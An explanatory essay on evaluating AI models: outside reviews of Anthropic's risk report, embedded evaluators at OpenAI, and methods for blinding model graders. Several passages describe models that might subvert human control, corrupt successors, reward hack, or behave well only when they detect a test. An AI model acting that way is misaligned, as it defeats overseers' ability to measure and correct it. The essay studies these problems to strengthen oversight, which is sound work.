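Outside reviewers have less stake than the developer in finding a model safe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

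The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. Reviewers may soften a draft in advance to avoid a veto, but there is no sign of that here, and their criticism was blunt.

The following month, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from AI-driven research had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time METR had seen extensive private data. Its accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

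METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it is the kind of material where an assessor's expectations could matter most. Outsiders cannot interpret it for themselves, whereas the letter writers who questioned Harris's prayer trial could at least add up a published table. METR could share its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know where the gaps are but cannot repeat the judgement.

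Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to give outside assessors internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said that evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for models that try to subvert human control. Apollo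 can publicly describe the limits on its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but argued that they had less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

OpenAI's arrangements include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These rules reduce an assessor's reasons to want a particular result, but they don't blind the assessor. Assessors working in OpenAI's offices know whose model they are examining, and they can expect a particular result even if they have no stake in it.

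The assessors' independence is also open to dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre which also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The objection is fair, though METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties have not made it compliant. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Blinding would help with the social ties, because assessors cannot favour a friend's model if they don't know which one it is, but it would not help with the lack of staff or authority.

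### Why a safety investigator may need to know the system

Safety investigators often cannot work blind. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model just before release misses some of the worst risks. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company that built it long before then, for example by trying to corrupt its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, including whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs and how staff respond to warnings. Models may also detect that they are being tested.

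An investigator cannot check a company's monitoring without knowing which company it is, or trace bad behaviour to a stage of training without knowing how the company trained the model. Blinding the investigator would remove the information that makes the investigation useful.

This is a good argument against blinding the investigation, but it applies less to grading what the investigators find. A team could divide the work:

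1. Investigators with full access search for worrying behaviour.
2. They remove names from the records and mix them with records from other models, including some ordinary ones.
3. Assessors who do not know the sources rate each record's severity by criteria that the team wrote beforehand.
4. The investigators match the ratings to the models and interpret them.

The division would not work for every finding. A model's style or a company's internal tools might reveal the source. Some actions are harmless in a test but alarming in real use, so the assessors may need background that also identifies the system. If the investigators search one model's records more thoroughly than another's, even perfectly blinded assessors will see more bad behaviour from that model. Searching every model's records equally thoroughly, or rating a random sample alongside the suspicious cases, would reduce this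 bias. The choice of what to count in the AIDS healing trial raised a similar problem.

Another safeguard is to choose the question before the investigation starts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Like registering a trial's endpoint in advance, this makes it harder for assessors to decide afterwards which findings count. It works only if the claims are worth testing, and a developer that writes its own claims can choose ones it expects to pass.

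## Where model graders can be blinded better than people, and where they cannot

Separating the search for evidence from the grading helps only if the grader cannot tell whose work it is reading. Testers can blind a language model grader in several ways that hospital researchers could not use.

A hospital assessor remembers earlier patients and may gradually work out which group is which. A tester can give a model grader a fresh context for every item, so it starts each time with only its instructions and the work. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026), a comparison of ways to train models to write app code, did this for 7,161 outputs. The grader saw the task, the original file and one finished file. The researchers withheld the model's name, how they had trained it, and whether the code had passed an automatic check, any of which might have swayed the score.

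Testers can also delete names and metadata from a file, whereas a neurologist has to meet the patient, who may mention the treatment. Testers can change the order of the material for every grading, too. Chae and colleagues shuffled the story ingredients in each selection and the criteria in the rubric. Ansari and colleagues also estimated how much a medical answer's position affected its rank, and correcting for that effect left the graders' average self-preference unchanged.

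### The same grader, with and without the label

The biggest advantage is that one grader can score the same item twice, once with the label and once without it. The Canadian multiple sclerosis trial needed two neurologists for each patient, because nobody can unlearn which treatment a patient received. A model grader in a fresh context has no memory of its first score, so a tester can calculate:

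label effect = average score with the label − average score without it

Repeating the grading shows how much of this difference could be random variation between runs. Suppose a grader's scores for one answer vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If it scores 50 answers once with the label and once without, the standard error of the average difference is 0.5 × √2 ÷ √50, or 0.1 points. A label effect of 0.3 points would be easy to distinguish from random variation. If the effect differs between documents, as it did in Popov's experiment, the tester needs more documents.

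Readers of Byrd's prayer trial can only work out how much observer bias would have been enough to produce his result, because nobody can now ask the same person to grade the same 393 hospital stays without knowing the groups. With a model grader, testers can measure the bias and publish it beside the result. In Chae's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored selections 0.30 points above its blinded scores when they were labelled as its own, and 0.34 points below when they were labelled as another model's. If Gemini graded its own work and a rival's under those labels, the labels could explain a gap of half a point in its own favour, but not a gap of two points.

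The same method can test any other information in a grader's prompt. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) initially gave its graders information that human raters in the original experiment never had. After this was discovered, the same three graders scored the same responses again with only that information removed.

This measures only the label's contribution, so the unlabelled score may still be biased.

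### A procedure for blind grading

Suppose a team wants to compare two models on 200 written answers from each. The team could work in this order:

1. Fix the rubric and the endpoint. The team writes down the criteria, the scale, the graders, the number of runs and the one comparison that will decide the result. In *SGHA* (2026), a study of systems that propose research problems, the researchers also tried each grader on practice examples, some vague and some well specified, to check that it applied the rubric as they intended.
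2. Strip identifiers. The team freezes the answers so that nobody can improve them later, and removes model names, file names and any sentence in which a model names itself. It also avoids running the grader inside an app that adds information of its own. In Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, the researchers describe how a coding tool quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text which that person had written.
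3. Normalise the format. A program gives every answer the same style of headings, quotation marks, dashes and spacing.
4. Shuffle. Each answer, rather than each system, gets its own random code. Somebody who takes no part in the grading keeps the key.
5. Grade. The grader scores each answer several times, in a fresh context each time.
6. Test for leaks. In separate contexts, the grader guesses which system wrote each answer. Asking during the grading would draw its attention to the source. The keyholder tells the team only how many guesses were right.
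7. Lock the scores. The team deposits them in a form that nobody can change unnoticed.
8. Reveal. The keyholder releases the key, and the team makes the comparison it planned.

If the leak test finds a leak, the team can return to the third step, change the formatting and grade everything again. This is safe because nobody yet knows which system is ahead. Once the key is revealed, the same change would be open to suspicion.

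### Proving when a score was fixed

Outsiders have to take the team's word that it locked the scores before it saw the names. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, the August 2026 paper by Pardasani and Singh, proposes checking this with a method called commit-and-reveal. It relies on a hash, a short string that a program computes from some data. Anyone with the data can compute the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from the string or find different data that produces it.

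The grader first scores an answer without knowing who wrote it. It then records a hash of the score and a secret random value, called a salt, on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. Next, the system that wrote the answer reveals its identity, and the grader publishes the score and the salt. A program on the ledger recomputes the hash and accepts the score only if it matches the recorded hash. A grader that committed to a 7 cannot later claim a 9, because it would need a salt that gives the 9 the same hash. The salt also keeps the score secret until the grader publishes it, since without a salt anyone could hash every possible score and see which one matched.

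A match proves that the score has not changed since the grader committed to it, but not that the grader was blind. An operator could give the grader the name beforehand, or run the grading ten times in private and commit to the most convenient score. Pardasani and Singh programmed their grader to withhold the name until it had committed, but outsiders still have to trust that the operator is running that program. The two suggest adding trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that can show outsiders what program is running. They also acknowledge that a grader might recognise an author by style.

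The hash provides most of the protection here, so a team could do nearly as well without a blockchain by sending its hashes to a journal or a competitor before the reveal.

The paper's pilot compared seven graders on 58 questions, using answers by three models, and no model graded its own answers. The researchers apparently ran the pilot by hand, refreshing a web page to clear the grader's context, and demonstrated the protocol separately. The pilot therefore provides evidence about how names affect scores, but it did not test whether the protocol keeps graders blind in practice.

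### A leak test

In the sixth step of the procedure, the grader guesses which of two equally common models wrote each of 400 answers. If it has no information, it should get about half right:

- Expected number correct: 400 × 0.5 = 200
- Standard error: √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10

Chance would produce between 180 and 220 correct guesses about 95% of the time. If the grader gets 260 right, identity is leaking, because a score six standard errors above chance would happen by luck only about once in a billion tests.

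The blinding index used for patients' guesses can also measure the size of this leak. With equal groups and 260 correct guesses out of 400, the index is 2 × 0.65 − 1, or 0.30. A grader that recognised the source of 30% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would get the same result on average. If a grader treats an inferred source like a stated one, a leak of this size would carry roughly 30% of the label effect into the supposedly blind scores.

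A result near 200 is reassuring but does not rule out a small leak. A grader with a true accuracy of 55% would get about 220 right, which is near the top of the range expected from guessing. The team would need about 780 answers for an 80% chance of detecting a leak that small.

A high score for guessing which model wrote each answer can also mislead. If one model is known to be stronger, the grader may attribute the better answers to it without recognising its style, just as patients who recover often guess correctly that they had the treatment. The team can check this by counting the guesses separately among answers that received the same grade. If the grader still beats chance there, quality is a poor explanation for its correct guesses.

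The choice of guesser matters too. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a program to identify which of seven models had written passages about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 53.1% after another model had paraphrased them, and 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time. But programs trained on examples of the same kinds of rewriting were right more than 99% of the time, so the rewritten passages still contained enough information to identify the model, and the first program had not learned to use it.

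A trained program can also find clues that a grader doesn't use, as the classifier in Chae's experiment may have done. It makes sense to run both tests, because the grader's own guesses are closer to what affects the scores, and the trained program gives a better idea of how much information remains.

### Style that survives cleaning

Current models are very good at guessing which model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers, and asked five models to name the author of each text without giving them a list of candidates.

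| Model doing the guessing | Right developer, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right developer, texts from eight others | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Removing the name therefore does little to hide the developer from the three best guessers when the texts come from the three largest laboratories. Blinding should work better for comparing two recent versions from one developer. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. That result overstates the protection, however, because choosing between two known candidates is easier than naming a model from scratch.

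Some clues to which model wrote a text are easy to remove. According to the models' explanations, GPT models use curly quotation marks and leave out the comma before "and" in a list, while Claude puts spaces around its dashes. Others are harder to remove because they are part of the writing itself. Claude's stories tend to end quietly, GPT's news articles point out gaps in the evidence, and Gemini's contain invented sources and quotations.

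In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much cleaning helps. They trained a classifier to tell apart eight models from different families, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| What the researchers did to the text | Source identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% |
| Had a model paraphrase all of it | 72% |
| Removed openings, endings, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 67% |
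| Both | 56% |

Even after the harshest treatment, the classifier was right more than four times as often as it would have been by chance. Few graders could judge an answer fairly without its punctuation, opening or ending.

Comparisons between people and AI are even harder to blind, because a model grader can usually distinguish a professional's writing from an AI system's if it checks for the difference. In Desai's tests, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. A grader may even identify the professional. Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public.

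### Transcripts of agents at work

An AI agent leaves a record of every command it ran, every file it opened and every error it encountered. The record often names the agent's tools, and some tools exist in only one company's software. Testers can replace the tool names with neutral ones, such as "read file" for any tool that opens a file. But the record still shows the agent's habits, such as how often it checks its work or how it comments on its progress.

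These habits can affect a grader's verdict. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models read transcripts of real sessions and judge whether each came from a test. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. Which model produced a transcript explained 11% of the variation in the ratings, and the researchers traced this mainly to the model's style rather than to the users' tasks. Replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. The result shows that a transcript's style can shift a model's judgement of it, although the study did not ask for grades of quality.

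### Rewriting can remove what is being graded

If style reveals the author, testers can have another model rewrite every answer. This is reasonable when style isn't being graded. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, restyled code and discarded the 2% of rewrites that no longer gave the same output. They also asked 30 people to compare answers before and after two words were replaced, and the people detected no difference in quality.

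A full rewrite of prose can't be checked so simply. If the rubric rewards clarity, the rewriter changes an answer's grade whenever it makes a confused answer clearer or a well-written one less clear. It may also correct mistakes, which would help the weaker system more. Cutting all answers to the same length would hide one clue to the author, but it could also remove detail that an answer needs to be complete. In Ansari's study, doubling the length of an answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better.

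The rewriter also adds its own style. In Chae's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the research proposals and was not a grader. But one of the ten graders, Claude Opus 4.7, is from the same family, so the style of the rewritten proposals might have been familiar to it.

A more drastic approach is to hide the original answers from the grader when it decides. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026), a grader first extracted the strengths, errors and evidence from two answers, then chose a winner from those extracts alone. The researchers found that this made the grading worse. Blinding a grader is useful only if it can still see what it needs to judge the answers.

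### Graders related to the system they grade

Testers can remove a model from the panel that grades its own work, as Mahbub and Feng recommend. Removing its whole family is safer, because models in the same family probably write in similar styles. Ansari's graders ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than graders from other families did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it does not show how much the models favoured others in their family.

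Models from different companies can also be related. Some developers train their models on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and the new model may pick up the stronger model's style. Desai's three best guessers attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% of texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot, so it could recognise at least one of the company's models. The researchers consider the pattern consistent with Anthropic's reports that both companies had distilled Claude, though it is not proof.

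A panel of graders from different companies may therefore be less independent than it appears. The five graders in *SGHA* came from five providers, but they included both Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K3. Relying on one grader is riskier. In their experiment, Ansari and colleagues found the strongest self-preference in the two OpenAI models, and they cite a review that found OpenAI's models to be the most common graders in medical AI studies.

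### Choices that people still make

Even a perfectly blinded grader applies a rubric that somebody chose. When Ansari's team removed the rubric and asked for an overall ranking, the graders picked the same best answer 87% of the time but ranked all eight answers in the same order only 16% of the time. A developer whose model ranks in the middle could gain a place or two from a different rubric.

The choice of measure can matter even more. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other graders did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on the five-point rubric. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing these results could report either that Terra overrates its own answers or that it underrates them. If Bronson's account is right, the AIDS trial's late choice of endpoint created the same kind of problem.

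*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* illustrates the danger of choosing among results. Its abstract highlights a 7.00-point rise in the scores GLM 5.1 gave when names were shown (P = .02). That figure covers only Sarvam M's answers to a small set of questions about the computer-chip rivalry between countries. Across all 29 subjective questions, the same grader's shift for the same model was 2.69 points (P = .12). The paper's two main tables contain 36 comparisons, three of them significant at the 5% level. If the comparisons were independent and names had no effect, three or more would be significant about 27% of the time. Locking each score on a blockchain would not have stopped anyone from choosing which comparison to put in the abstract.

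*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an occasional sealed exam to limit such choices. The organisers would publish the rules and scoring in advance but not release the questions until after the exam. Developers would submit fixed versions of their models beforehand, and one team would run every model in the same way. This would make it hard to tune a model to the exam or change the scoring after seeing the results. It would not fix a badly chosen scoring rule, and each set of questions could be used only once.

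### When the system recognises the test

The system being tested may also detect the test. Blinding the grader does not prevent this, just as blinding the nurses in STEP did not prevent patients from knowing that strangers were praying for them. If a model behaves well only because it has detected a test, the grader will accurately record good behaviour that may not occur in ordinary use.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind each transcript was. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest did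 best, so models released since may well score higher.

This measures what models can do when asked, not what they notice or act on unprompted. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Aranguri and Bloom in which Kimi K2.5 refused more requests because it stated that it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that such statements had little effect on what reasoning models did.

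Li's team recommends that developers publish a recognition score beside each safety result, so that readers can judge how much to trust the result. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.
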